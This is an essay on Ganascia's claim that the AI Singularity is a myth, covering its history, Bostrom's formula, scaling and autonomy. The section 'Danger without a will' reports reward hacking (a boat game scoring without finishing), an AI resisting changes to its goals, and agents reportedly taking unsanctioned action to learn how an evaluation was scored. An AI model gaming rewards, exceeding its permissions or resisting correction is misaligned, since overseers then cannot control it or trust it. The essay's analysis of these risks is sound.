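# Jean-Gabriel Ganascia's Thinkerview interview and his case against the AI Singularity

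## The interview, its guest and the idea of a Singularity

Jean-Gabriel Ganascia is a French computer scientist and philosopher at Sorbonne University. The wider public knows him for arguing that the technological Singularity is a myth. The Singularity is a predicted moment when machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast for people to foresee or control. Some who predict it hope for it and others dread it. Ganascia thinks both groups misjudge what computers are, and that the real trouble will come from the people who own the machines.

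Ganascia made his case against the Singularity in a long interview on Thinkerview, a French web channel. No dated page or transcript of it has been found, so its title, exact length and questions remain unknown. The marketing consultant Yann Gourvennec interviewed him on much of the same subject in Visionary Marketing's *AGI (General Artificial Intelligence), Myth or Reality?* (2024), which is better documented.

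### Thinkerview

Thinkerview broadcasts long, unedited conversations live. According to *Searching for Sky*, Vescera's profile of the channel, the guest sits on a plain grey chair and answers an off-camera man who goes only by "Sky". Sky lives in Paris, used to be a hacker and has no formal background in journalism. The interviews average about two hours, though one with the left-wing politician Jean-Luc Mélenchon ran to nearly five. The channel began in 2013, rose to prominence in 2018 with the yellow vest protests against fuel taxes, and had more than 1.1 million subscribers by 2023.

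Thinkerview's stated aims include testing ideas by finding their flaws and limits, and hearing points of view that get little media coverage. How well it tests ideas is doubtful, since Sky rarely interrupts guests. Vescera cites Michel Collon, a Belgian essayist who claimed on the channel in 2016 that the CIA was training European followers of Islamic State. Collon offered no proof, and Sky did not press for any. The programme leaves much of the checking to viewers, who can flag doubtful statements on a site called CaptainFact. Vescera dates that arrangement to 2018 and notes that people listening on YouTube or a podcast app never see the flags. The format gives a scientist room to develop an argument that depends on definitions, but a mistake about a date or a signature can easily go unchallenged.

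The channel had already covered AI in 2017. Thinkerview's *Laurent Alexandre* (2017) announces a live interview for the morning of 8 November with Alexandre, a surgeon and entrepreneur who argued that people would have to enhance their brains to keep up with machines. The page links to CaptainFact for fact-checking, so either the practice is older than Vescera thinks or somebody added the link later. TheTVDB's *Cédric Villani* (2020), a television database entry, lists a 79-minute conversation on the evening of 5 December 2017 with Villani, a Fields medallist and member of parliament who was then preparing a report on AI for the French government.

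### Ganascia's career

Ganascia trained as an engineer and a philosopher and moved early into AI. We Make Future's *Jean-Gabriel Ganascia*, a conference biography, lists a doctorate on knowledge-based systems in 1983 and a higher doctorate, the French *thèse d'État*, on symbolic machine learning in 1987. A knowledge-based system is a program that holds an expert's knowledge as explicit statements and rules and draws conclusions from them. In symbolic machine learning, the program works out such rules from examples, in a form that a person can read. Most of the AI that has alarmed people in the past decade uses neural networks instead, which learn by adjusting a huge set of numerical weights that nobody can read as rules. Ganascia has spent his working life with machines that learn, which probably helps explain why he is not impressed by the mere fact that a machine can improve itself.

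He does his research at LIP6, Sorbonne University's computer science laboratory. WAICF's *Jean-Gabriel Ganascia*, another conference biography, says he leads a team there on cognitive agents and symbolic learning. He sat on the ethics committee of the CNRS, France's national research organisation, from 2011 to 2016 and chaired it from 2017 to 2021. SCAI's *Ganascia Jean-Gabriel*, his page at the university's AI centre, also lists him as chair of the ethics committee at Pôle emploi, the French public employment service. By late 2024, OECD's *Jean-Gabriel Ganascia* credited him with more than 500 papers and about a dozen books for general readers. He has also written a novel under the name Gabriel Naëj ("Jean" backwards), about a young man whose dead mother has arranged for her consciousness to live on in a robot.

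Ganascia's book *Le mythe de la Singularité* (2017) made him a regular guest in debates about the Singularity. Its subtitle asks whether we should fear artificial intelligence, and it won a Roberval prize, a French award for writing on technology. Broadcasters still invite him to discuss the subject. SCAI's *Professors interviewed in a France Culture podcast* (2025) announces him as a guest on a radio programme about AI that could surpass humans, in the week before the Paris AI summit.

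### Where the idea comes from

Ganascia traces the Singularity to the 1950s, and he is right about the word. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published a tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann, one of the designers of the modern computer. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not go on. The remark concerns the pace of technological change, not intelligent machines.

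I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, brought machines into the idea of a Singularity. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

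Good showed that a machine better than us at everything would be better than us at building machines. He did not show that each round of improvement would be as large or as quick as the one before, though much of his argument depends on this.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist, joined the two ideas. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) argued that our models of the future would stop working once greater-than-human intelligence arrived, because we could not simulate the minds driving events. He named four ways it could arrive: a computer could become superhumanly intelligent, a large network could do so, people could be linked to computers so closely that the combination counted as superhuman, or biology could improve the human brain. From the start, then, the word covered more scenarios than an AI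 turning on its makers.

Vinge also gave dates. Ganascia told Visionary Marketing that Vinge and other early writers had predicted the Singularity for 2023 and that it was clearly not here yet. This is a little unfair to Vinge. He wrote that the technical means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, which gives 2023, but he also wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Four years of that range remain.

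In *The Singularity Is Near*, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) argued that information technologies improve exponentially, with Moore's law (the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years) as the best-known case. He expected machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and the Singularity to arrive in 2045. He also predicted that people would merge with machines and escape the limits of the body. This makes him a central figure in transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits, including death, through technology. The philosopher Anne Alombert, writing in La Vie des idées (2025), calls him its founder, though the biologist Julian Huxley was already using the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s. She also criticizes transhumanist writing for taking words that belong to persons, such as intelligence, learning and agency, and applying them to devices as if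 their meaning stayed the same. Ganascia has a similar worry about the word "intelligence".

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Oxford, mostly dropped the word Singularity because it had gathered too many meanings. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, defined his own term as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The definition is about performance only, and neither consciousness nor a will of one's own appears in it. Bostrom also filled part of the gap in Good's argument with a simple formula for how fast a system improves:

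rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort going into the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists being improved. While people do the designing, the top of the fraction grows slowly. Once the system does most of the work on itself, the top grows in step with the system's own intelligence, *I*, and everything depends on the bottom:

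- If recalcitrance stays constant, the rate of improvement is proportional to *I*. Intelligence then grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals, and never reaches a special point.
- If recalcitrance falls in proportion as *I* rises, the rate is proportional to *I*². The curve then goes to infinity at a finite date, which is what a mathematician would call a singularity.
- If recalcitrance rises in proportion to *I*, because each discovery makes the next one harder, the two effects cancel and progress is a straight line.

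No physical system reaches infinity, so the second case can only describe part of the curve. Under the formula, a believer and a sceptic can both accept that machines will help to design machines, yet disagree about how quickly the easy improvements run out, without either making a mistake in logic.

Bostrom's book came out in the summer of 2014, and public warnings followed within months. Elon Musk recommended it in August, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and in October he told an audience at MIT that with AI "we are summoning the demon". Stephen Hawking had already signed a newspaper article in May with the AI researcher Stuart Russell and two physicists, which said that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. In December he told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the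 human race". Neither Musk nor Hawking worked in AI, but their fame brought the idea to many more people than the few who had read Good or Vinge. Ganascia's book appeared amid this publicity.

### How Ganascia separates the terms

In the conversation with Gourvennec, Ganascia insists that the Singularity, artificial general intelligence and superintelligence are related but not interchangeable. He describes the Singularity to Visionary Marketing as a story about a break in history, in which machines become as powerful as humans. Then humanity disappears, or it submits to the machines, or people graft themselves onto machines and download their consciousness into computers to go on living in robot bodies.

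Ganascia describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the engineering claim that machines, which can already mimic particular cognitive functions, will one day be able to mimic them all with current techniques. This claim does not involve downloading a mind. He credits Bostrom with the idea of superintelligence, in which machines become more intelligent than humans, and regards AGI as the gateway to it.

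Ganascia says that the Singularity always presupposed a general intelligence that machines could emulate in full. If he is right, showing that AGI is impossible would also rule out a machine-driven Singularity. Finding the Singularity far-fetched, however, is not an argument against AGI, because a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities could exist without any break in history.

So he needs an argument against AGI itself, and he offers two. One is that intelligence cannot be general because it varies from person to person. He cites the psychologist Howard Gardner, who holds that there are several separate intelligences (musical, spatial, linguistic and so on), and brain imaging, which shows different people using different areas for the same task. This argument is weak, because psychologists have known since Charles Spearman's work in 1904 that people who do well on one kind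 of mental test tend to do well on the others, and Gardner's theory has never had much experimental support. More importantly, AGI in the engineers' sense needs breadth, whether that comes from one faculty or a hundred. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and such systems would be no less possible if Gardner were right.

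His other argument concerns consciousness. He describes intelligence as a set of cognitive abilities and says machines may well emulate each of them better than humans do, but would still not be more intelligent than us, "since they have no consciousness". This is a large concession, because a machine that outperformed people at every cognitive ability would meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, even if Ganascia would not call it more intelligent than us. It would also meet most of OpenAI's definition of AGI, except that whether it was "highly autonomous" would depend on what that phrase means. The remaining disagreement is over whether such a machine would want anything.

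Ganascia is also inexact about his opponents' positions. He told Gourvennec that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, had co-signed an 88-page article saying that today's machines show signs of consciousness. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious, though it found no obvious technical barrier to building one that met its criteria. Ganascia also said that Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models. Hinton did not sign it, but two months later he and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction.

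In the interview, Ganascia argues that AI is a scientific discipline that has been extraordinarily successful at simulating separate functions such as perception, reasoning, memory and communication. He says that language models write well by choosing words according to probabilities, but that this does not make what they write true. In 2024 he still enjoyed tripping them up with altered logic puzzles. He considers a machine that rewrites its own program to be doing ordinary machine learning. He compares computers to Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century calculating machine, which produced effects close to thought but gave no reason to believe it had a will. He therefore thinks that machines will not become autonomous, though people must make sure that they stay under human control. He has worked on AI for decades and says that he has never seen a "non-human mind" of the kind the open letter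 warned about. He is more concerned about the people who own the technology, and names Altman and Musk.

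## Whether faster computers and learning machines lead to a Singularity

The two technical reasons people usually give for expecting a Singularity are that computers keep getting faster and that machines can now learn. Ganascia accepts both facts but denies that they lead to the Singularity that Kurzweil and others predict.

### Moore's law and its limits

In *Le mythe de la Singularité*, Ganascia objects that Moore's law describes a past trend in one industry. Unlike a law of physics, it is no reason to expect the next decade to resemble the last. The trend continued because chip makers spent heavily to sustain it.

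If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, it doubles ten times in twenty years and grows about a thousandfold (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Long extrapolations depend heavily on the doubling time. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* uses eighteen months and arrives at roughly a ten-billion-fold gain over fifty years. A doubling time of two years gives a gain of about 34 million-fold over the same period, about three hundred times smaller. In 1965 Moore started with a doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed it to every two years.

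Transistors also face a physical limit. A silicon atom is about a fifth of a nanometre across, and the finest parts of today's transistors are only a few dozen atoms wide. Until about 2005, a smaller transistor could also switch faster without making the chip hotter. Since then, the clock speeds of ordinary processors have risen slowly. People disagree about whether Moore's law is already over, including two company heads who each had products to sell that suited his answer. Leroux and Larivée (2025), in *Les promesses de la singularité technologique*, recall that in 2022 the head of Nvidia declared the law finished and the head of Intel declared it alive a few days later.

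Kurzweil had already answered this objection in 2005. He measured calculations per second per thousand dollars instead of counting transistors, and traced the curve back to around 1900, long before the chip. In his account, five technologies had sustained the growth in turn: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Each improved more slowly as it matured, and the next took over. He expected three-dimensional circuits to follow.

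This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that progress must end when transistors stop shrinking. But it doesn't remove Ganascia's objection, because it also extrapolates from the past, this time from four handovers. Engineers tend to look less far ahead than Kurzweil, whose date for the Singularity was forty years away when he published it. The Académie des technologies' *Les technologies matérielles supports du numérique futur* (2022) judged popular predictions about computing, some of which it called utopian, by what industry could build in ten to fifteen years.

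The computing power used to train leading AI models has grown faster than Moore's law. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that it had been growing four- to fivefold a year, whereas doubling every two years is only 41% a year. Much of the difference came from companies buying far more chips and running them for longer. So a slowdown in chip improvement would not have stopped the recent progress, but spending cannot keep growing that fast indefinitely.

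### Computing power, cost and intelligence

Ganascia also says that more computing power is not more intelligence. Taken literally, this is true, because a faster computer running the same program gives the same answer sooner. A chess program from 1980 would play better on a modern machine but still could not read a letter.

For neural networks the relation is closer than this suggests. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), trained many language models of different sizes and measured their loss, a number for how badly a model predicts the next word of a text. With the best model size for each budget, the loss fell along a smooth curve:

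loss ∝ (computing power)^(−0.05)

A thousand times more computing power therefore multiplies the loss by 1,000^(−0.05), or about 0.71, a reduction of less than a third at enormous expense. But models with lower loss turned out to be able to translate, write programs and solve problems that smaller ones could not, although nobody had programmed those abilities one by one. In practice, computing power has been one of the largest contributors to these abilities.

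Cheaper computing does not show that a Singularity is coming. The price of running a model can fall year after year while the best models get no better. Steady doubling is exponential growth, but as Princeton CITP points out, a literal singularity requires growth faster than any exponential. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, would have to fall as the machines improved.

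Lower computing prices also matter to the argument because a laboratory that can run a thousand copies of a model for the former price of one can test many more ideas for the next model. This raises what Bostrom calls optimisation power. How much it speeds up progress depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find, which can't be determined from price trends.

### How machines learn

Ganascia's argument about learning is more ambitious, because it is meant to hold however fast the hardware gets. He says that machines learn inside a frame that people supply. What the frame consists of depends on the kind of learning:

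- In supervised learning, people give the program examples with the right answers attached, such as radar traces labelled "tank" or "not a tank". The program adjusts itself until its answers match the labels, and then classifies new cases.
- In unsupervised learning, the examples have no labels, and the program looks for groups or patterns. People still decide how to describe each example and what counts as a resemblance.
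- In reinforcement learning, the program tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for the results. It learns to choose the actions that bring the largest expected total. People write the rule that gives out the reward.

Language models combine these methods. They first learn to predict the next word in a vast body of text, where the text itself provides the right answer. Reinforcement learning then trains them further, for example on mathematical problems whose solutions a computer can check.

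Ganascia concludes that a learning program does not form new concepts, since it works with the descriptions it was given. This was a fair account of the symbolic systems he built, in which a programmer chose the vocabulary of the rules, but it fits neural networks less well. An image network receives only the brightness of each pixel, and it develops its own detectors for edges, textures and eyes as it learns to label images. The successors of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best Go players, needed even less from people. Leroux and Larivée note that they play chess, shogi and Atari games without prior instruction. People still supplied the games and defined winning, but the programs developed the strategies themselves.

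Ganascia is not consistent about creativity. In La Réserve Magazine's undated interview *Is our human authenticity under threat from artificial intelligence?*, he says that machines will not start imagining things or writing great novels, though they can simulate parts of the creative process. His own team once had a program recombine the elements of jazz improvisation, and musicians found the results interesting. In a 2024 conversation with Visionary Marketing, he goes further and agrees with Alan Turing that a machine creates something when it surprises us, and that even a very short program can do that. He cares there about whether the machine has a will that could oppose ours.

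### Technical and philosophical autonomy

Ganascia (2018) draws his most careful distinction about the will in *La révolution de l'Intelligence artificielle (IA) en autonomie*, an article in a French defence journal. He starts with the Greek roots of "autonomy", *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law). An autonomous being gives itself its own laws. The word described cities before Enlightenment philosophers applied it to people, who become free by knowingly adopting rules and keeping to them. This is philosophical autonomy, which Ganascia says even people never fully reach, because hunger, pain or anger can rule their behaviour.

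Engineers say a machine has technical autonomy when a chain of physical causes runs from its sensors to its actions without a person intervening. Ganascia's example is a self-driving car. Someone tells it to go to the swimming pool, and it works out the turns, gear changes and braking. A car with philosophical autonomy might refuse to go because parking there is awkward or because it would rather do something else. Nobody would buy such a car, and he argues that no responsible officer would want a weapon of that kind either. He also argues that nothing in present AI shows how to build one.

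In the UNESCO Courier's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Ganascia concludes that machines pose no existential threat to humanity because they have no will and pursue only the goals people give them.

The distinction is useful and corrects much careless talk about machines "deciding" things, but some of the claims he bases on it are weaker. He writes that artificial agents merely execute the instructions people wrote for them and come down to perfectly identified causal sequences. This is wrong for a large neural network. People wrote the training procedure, but nobody wrote the billions of weights that produce the behaviour, and researchers can explain only parts of what those weights do. He also says that a thing moved by material forces is not the origin of its actions. By that standard, people are not the origin of their actions either, unless human brains work by something other than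 material forces.

The line between choosing actions and choosing goals is also less sharp than the car suggests. A car that drives to the pool has little to decide, but a system asked to "improve our sales" has to set dozens of intermediate goals, most of which the person who asked may never hear about. In *IA, quo vadis ?* (2026), the philosopher Daniel Andler and the cognitive scientist Mehdi Khamassi maintain that AGI requires some degree of autonomy. Ganascia could take that as support, but it also gives companies trying to build AGI a reason to leave more and more of these intermediate choices to their systems.

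### The results of 2026

In August 2026 a sceptic could still say with some confidence that machines did not have new ideas. Imperatrice (2026) reported in *« Les IA ne savent pas sauter »* that Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thought current models could not make the leap to a truly new idea.

On 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, together with a version that a computer can check. Subhash Khot had proposed the conjecture in 2002, and complexity theorists had tried to prove or refute it ever since. It concerns puzzles in which each variable can take one of *k* values, and each constraint links two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. Khot conjectured that for any small numbers ε and δ there is a *k* for which it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which some assignment satisfies at least a share 1 − ε of the constraints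 from puzzles in which no assignment satisfies more than a share δ. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The proof implies that for many practical optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard.

In 2018, Ganascia listed theorem proving among the achievements of AI, so a machine proving a theorem is consistent with his account. A proof that specialists had failed to find for two decades is harder to reconcile with it. He could answer that the proof rearranges existing mathematical ideas and contains no concept as new as zero or the group once was. Very few human mathematicians would meet that standard, however, and a limit that most experts share cannot keep machines below human level. His claim that machines do not form new concepts now needs a much narrower meaning.

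The proof does not contradict Ganascia's claim that machines do not choose their own ends. Khot posed the problem, OpenAI wanted it solved, and nothing suggests that a model chose to work on it. Yet an intelligence explosion does not require a machine to do so. People can assign a model the goal of designing a better one, and technical autonomy is enough to pursue it. Bostrom's recalcitrance could still prevent an explosion, but it does not depend on whether machines have philosophical autonomy.

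Scientists disagree about whether to call recent progress in AI "superintelligence". After a mathematician used Anthropic's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November, Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, said that superintelligence was arriving, as reported by Imperatrice (2026) in *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*. His former colleague Yann LeCun replied that an AI that still cannot drive is an odd sort of superintelligence. The machine learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan told Libération in the autumn that superintelligence was "a science-fiction term", according to Cerf (2026) in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*. LeCun's point that AI's abilities are uneven is fair, but it leaves open how far the strongest ones can go.

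No detailed statement by Ganascia on AGI from 2025 or 2026 has been found. In October 2024, when Visionary Marketing asked whether LeCun's belief in AGI might change his mind, he answered "Absolutely not!" and blamed a misunderstanding of the word "intelligence". In the UNESCO Courier in 2018, he had attributed AGI to a fertile imagination fed by science fiction. He wrote in the same article that AI rests on the conjecture that every cognitive function, including scientific discovery, can be described precisely enough for a computer to reproduce it. He called this conjecture open and said nothing had yet disproved it. If the conjecture is open, AGI in the engineers' sense is open too, and the evidence of 2026 has moved in its favour.

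### Danger without a will

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* accepts that machines pursue only the goals we give them, but argues that they could still be dangerous. Bostrom argues that intelligence and final goals are independent, so almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal, including a stupid one. He adds that whatever a system's goal is, it will usually do better if it keeps running, acquires resources, improves its abilities and stops anyone from changing that goal. In his best-known illustration, a superintelligence with the task of making paperclips follows its instructions and, without any hostility to people, turns the Earth into paperclips.

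Ganascia worries about a car that refuses to go to the pool, while Bostrom worries about one that drives there as fast as it can and runs over people in the road because its instructions didn't mention pedestrians.

Guillaud (2025), in *Intelligence artificielle générale*, calls the paperclip story a fantasy, and as a forecast it probably is one. The story assumes a single goal without limits, enormous power, and designers who notice nothing until it is too late. But the underlying fault, in which a program pursues the reward it was given instead of what its designers wanted, is common. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points instead of for finishing. The boat circled in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets and catching fire, and scored higher than human players without completing the course.

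A badly chosen reward in a game does no harm, and people can fix it the next morning. With more capable systems, they may notice the mistake later. The independent evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had taken unsanctioned action during a cybersecurity evaluation, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. The incident shows that machines without philosophical autonomy can escape the control Ganascia says people must keep, though it was far from a takeover and does not show that the agents had a will in his sense.

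## Why he calls the Singularity a myth

Ganascia thinks the case for a Singularity is poor. In *Le mythe de la Singularité*, he argues that many clever people believe in it anyway because the idea has the appeal of a religious story and suits the companies that spread it.

### What he means by a myth

When Ganascia calls the Singularity a myth, he mainly means that it is a story about where people come from and how things will end, not just a false belief. People accept such a story because they trust the teller or because it fits their hopes and fears, whereas a scientific theory makes claims that people can check. Ganascia thinks people mistake the Singularity for a theory because it comes with exponential curves, exact dates and the names of famous engineers.

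Leroux and Larivée, who draw heavily on Ganascia's book, say that borrowing the word "singularity" from mathematics makes a science-fiction idea look scientific. Ganascia makes a similar complaint about the term "artificial intelligence" in the UNESCO Courier. The founders of the field probably chose the name for its impact, and many people take it to mean an artificial being that competes with us, like the golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend.

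### The comparison with Gnosis

*Gnosis* is Greek for knowledge. Many Gnostic teachers of the second and third centuries held that a lesser, ignorant god had made the material world. They taught that a spark of the true God was trapped in human bodies, and that those who learned this secret could free it. Ganascia compares these beliefs with the Singularity on four points.

One parallel with Gnosticism is the belief that the world is defective. Transhumanists regard the human body as a poor design because it forgets, falls ill and dies. But the Gnostics mostly wanted to leave the material world, while Kurzweil wants to rebuild it and expects intelligence to spread through the matter of the universe. The wish to repair nature's defects is also common outside Gnosticism, as in medicine.

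The Gnostics also reserved the knowledge that brought salvation for initiates. Ganascia sees something similar in Sam Altman's warnings about machines taking over, which he paraphrased for Visionary Marketing as a message from experts to people who know nothing: "leave it all to us and we will help you!" The comparison fits the Singularity doctrine poorly, because Kurzweil's charts are published in paperback and anyone can check them. It fits the AI companies better, since they keep their strongest models and most of their training methods to themselves, though trade secrecy is enough to explain that.

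The hope of uploading minds looks like the closest match to Gnosticism. But uploading does not require dualism, the view that mind and body are separate things, although Leroux and Larivée argue that it does because otherwise there would be nothing to transfer. People who hope for uploading usually think of the mind as software that could run on any hardware, an idea that Soft Machines' *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life* traces among Kurzweil and other transhumanists. Software needs a machine to run on, whereas the Gnostic spark could exist without matter. A strict materialist can therefore think uploading is possible in principle and still doubt that anyone could read a brain in enough detail or that the copy would be the same person.

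Finally, the Singularity is supposed to bring a break in time, after which nothing is as it was. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) finds such predictions well before computers. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction to a "Law of Acceleration". Five years later he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

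Believers can predict a rupture from the smooth continuation of Moore's law without the contradiction that Leroux and Larivée see, because a steady process can produce a sudden change, as when water on a steady flame warms gradually and then boils. A more serious difficulty is that if the break hides everything beyond it, nobody should be able to describe life afterwards, yet Kurzweil does so at length. The idea of the Singularity also doesn't require a break. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) divides it into acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, and discusses the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity.

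In *Is transhumanism a form of gnosis?* (2019), Deprez pointed out that critics often call transhumanists Gnostics without explaining why. He tested the label against the philosopher Hans Jonas's account of Gnosis, looking at the rejection of the body and at the Singularity. He concluded that it is right to see transhumanism in religious terms but difficult to see it as Gnosis, and suggested a new Joachimism instead. Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century abbot, taught that history passes through three ages and that the last was near. The comparison with Joachim suits Kurzweil better, since Joachim expected the great change to happen within history.

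Some writers use "Gnosis" much more loosely. In *Cybergnosis*, Martinjak (2025) treats it as a universal human longing for transcendent knowledge, a definition broad enough to include both the Singularity and much of philosophy.

### Whether a religious form counts against an idea

None of this shows that the Singularity will not happen. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Belgian priest and physicist, proposed that the universe began as a single "primeval atom". Some physicists distrusted the idea partly because it sounded like Genesis, but it turned out to be broadly right. Kammerer (2013), in *Singularité technologique, Singularité théologique*, argues that even an atheist who believes only in matter should take seriously the possibility that a godlike being will one day exist.

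The comparison to Gnosis also fits some believers much better than others. It fits Kurzweil, who promises immortality and gives a date. Good and Bostrom argued from premises about machines that design machines, and a reader who disagrees can say which premise is wrong. Most of the public argument in 2026 has been about their version, and calling it Gnosis does not show which premise is false.

Even without the technical arguments, the comparison helps identify what people have added to the engineering. A machine that designs better machines would not by itself make anyone immortal or put human minds into robots. Kurzweil presents these ideas together, probably because they make a better story that way, but each needs its own evidence. The religious appeal may also help explain why people still believe in the Singularity after predicted dates have passed without it.

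Skeptics of the Singularity can engage in wishful thinking too. Ganascia made a comforting prophecy of his own when he told La Réserve Magazine he was convinced that "we will always maintain power over the decisions to be taken".

### Firefighters who start fires

Ganascia compares the technology companies to *pompiers pyromanes*, firefighters who start fires, because they warn of a danger they are creating themselves. The warning makes them look responsible. It also gets the public arguing about a machine that might one day rule the world and paying less attention to the power the companies already have. According to Leroux and Larivée, he suggests that the companies' motives include hubris, publicity and political advantage.

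The neuroscientist Frédéric Alexandre and Comte (2021), in *L'IA, entre fascination et rejet*, illustrate the distraction with self-driving cars, which people in the late 2010s expected within a few years. They debated whether such a car should save its passengers or a child in the road, a version of the trolley problem from 1960s moral philosophy, and neglected the question of whether self-driving cars were a good idea in the first place.

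Elon Musk fits Ganascia's description best. He set up a new AI company, xAI, in March 2023 and later that month signed the open letter calling for a pause. He also promotes brain implants as a way for people to keep up with machines. Ganascia objected in La Réserve Magazine that whoever controlled such an implant could put anything into a person's brain or erase everything in it.

The argument explains less well where the idea came from. Good and Vinge had no AI company to promote. In La Vie des idées, Anne Alombert calls transhumanism the main ideology of Silicon Valley, one that serves its companies, and mentions that Kurzweil became a director of engineering at Google. But he joined in 2012, seven years after *The Singularity Is Near* was published. Companies did not invent the belief, though they may have amplified it because it was useful to them.

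People can also sincerely fear what they are building. *Making AI Inevitable* notes that Vinge listed the desire for competitive advantage among the forces leading to a Singularity. A company that agrees with him may conclude that somebody will build the dangerous machine anyway, so the company should build it first. That reasoning is convenient and has probably sped up the race, but people can offer it without lying.

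Leroux and Larivée add that companies risk little by raising the alarm, because most people will be relieved if no Singularity comes. They compare this to the warnings about the year 2000 bug. The example fits poorly, since programmers spent years correcting the date fault, which is a large part of why so little went wrong.

### The slowdown calls of 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him.

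In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) said a law should require companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. It should also let the government block risky training and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry bending regulation to its own advantage (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). The charge has some merit, because a large company can handle inspections and paperwork more easily than a small rival, and if everyone waits 90 days, the leader stays ahead. But Amodei's plan would also let a government stop Anthropic's own training runs, which is a large concession to make for good publicity.

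Sacks and Ganascia are both suspicious of the companies' motives. Sacks treats his suspicion as a reason against the proposed law, while Ganascia wants the public to be more vigilant about the owners of AI. Outside testers would help the public do that.

Michael I. Jordan had dismissed the September calls as "theater" in his interview with Cerf for Libération. He thinks the companies know they will carry on, and that they want to control how governments regulate them. He also linked the warnings to plans to sell shares. A listed company has to explain missed targets to its shareholders every quarter, and "we're saving humanity" is a ready-made excuse. Anthropic went public on 19 November in the largest share offering on record (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, November 2026). The timing fits Jordan's reading but does not prove it. Better evidence would be whether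 the companies support a strict law that someone else drafted.

Recent events support Ganascia's claim about distraction less than his claim about image. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, September 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. His warning drew attention to the companies' conduct. Jordan doubts the motives of people who resign in this way, since they win attention and keep their stock options. Even if he is right, their warnings do not help their former employers.

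The firefighter argument is harder to apply to Yoshua Bengio. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), he urged safety-minded staff to quit. He works outside the companies and has no frontier model to sell, and if staff followed his advice, the companies would lose the employees who make them look responsible. He founded a nonprofit safety laboratory, LawZero, which might hire a few of those who leave, but that interest is small compared with the ones Ganascia has in mind. Jordan, who is scathing about most of the people issuing warnings, calls Bengio "a little different" because he works directly on safety. Someone who thinks Bengio is wrong has to answer what he says about the risk.

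### Jorion, Alexandre and Jordan

Paul Jorion, an anthropologist and economist who has also worked in AI, thinks the Singularity happened in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. He discussed the subject on *Xerfi Canal*, a French business channel (Jorion, 2025). Ganascia joked to Visionary Marketing that 2023 had brought no Singularity, "unless we've all already been downloaded onto machines without knowing". Both had seen the same products, but Jorion only requires a machine to overtake human intelligence, while Ganascia is looking for a break in human history. If informed people cannot agree on whether a prediction has come true, it is badly defined, and this supports Ganascia's complaint better than the parallel with Gnosis does.

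Laurent Alexandre, the surgeon and entrepreneur who appeared on Thinkerview in 2017, expects AI to surpass the intelligence of nearly all humans in 2027. He wants France to dismiss senior officials who do not understand AI, and he would forbid AI to improve itself without supervision. The date is convenient for him because he has co-written a book about the 2027 presidential election, but it could still be right, and the 2026 results in mathematics already support his prediction.

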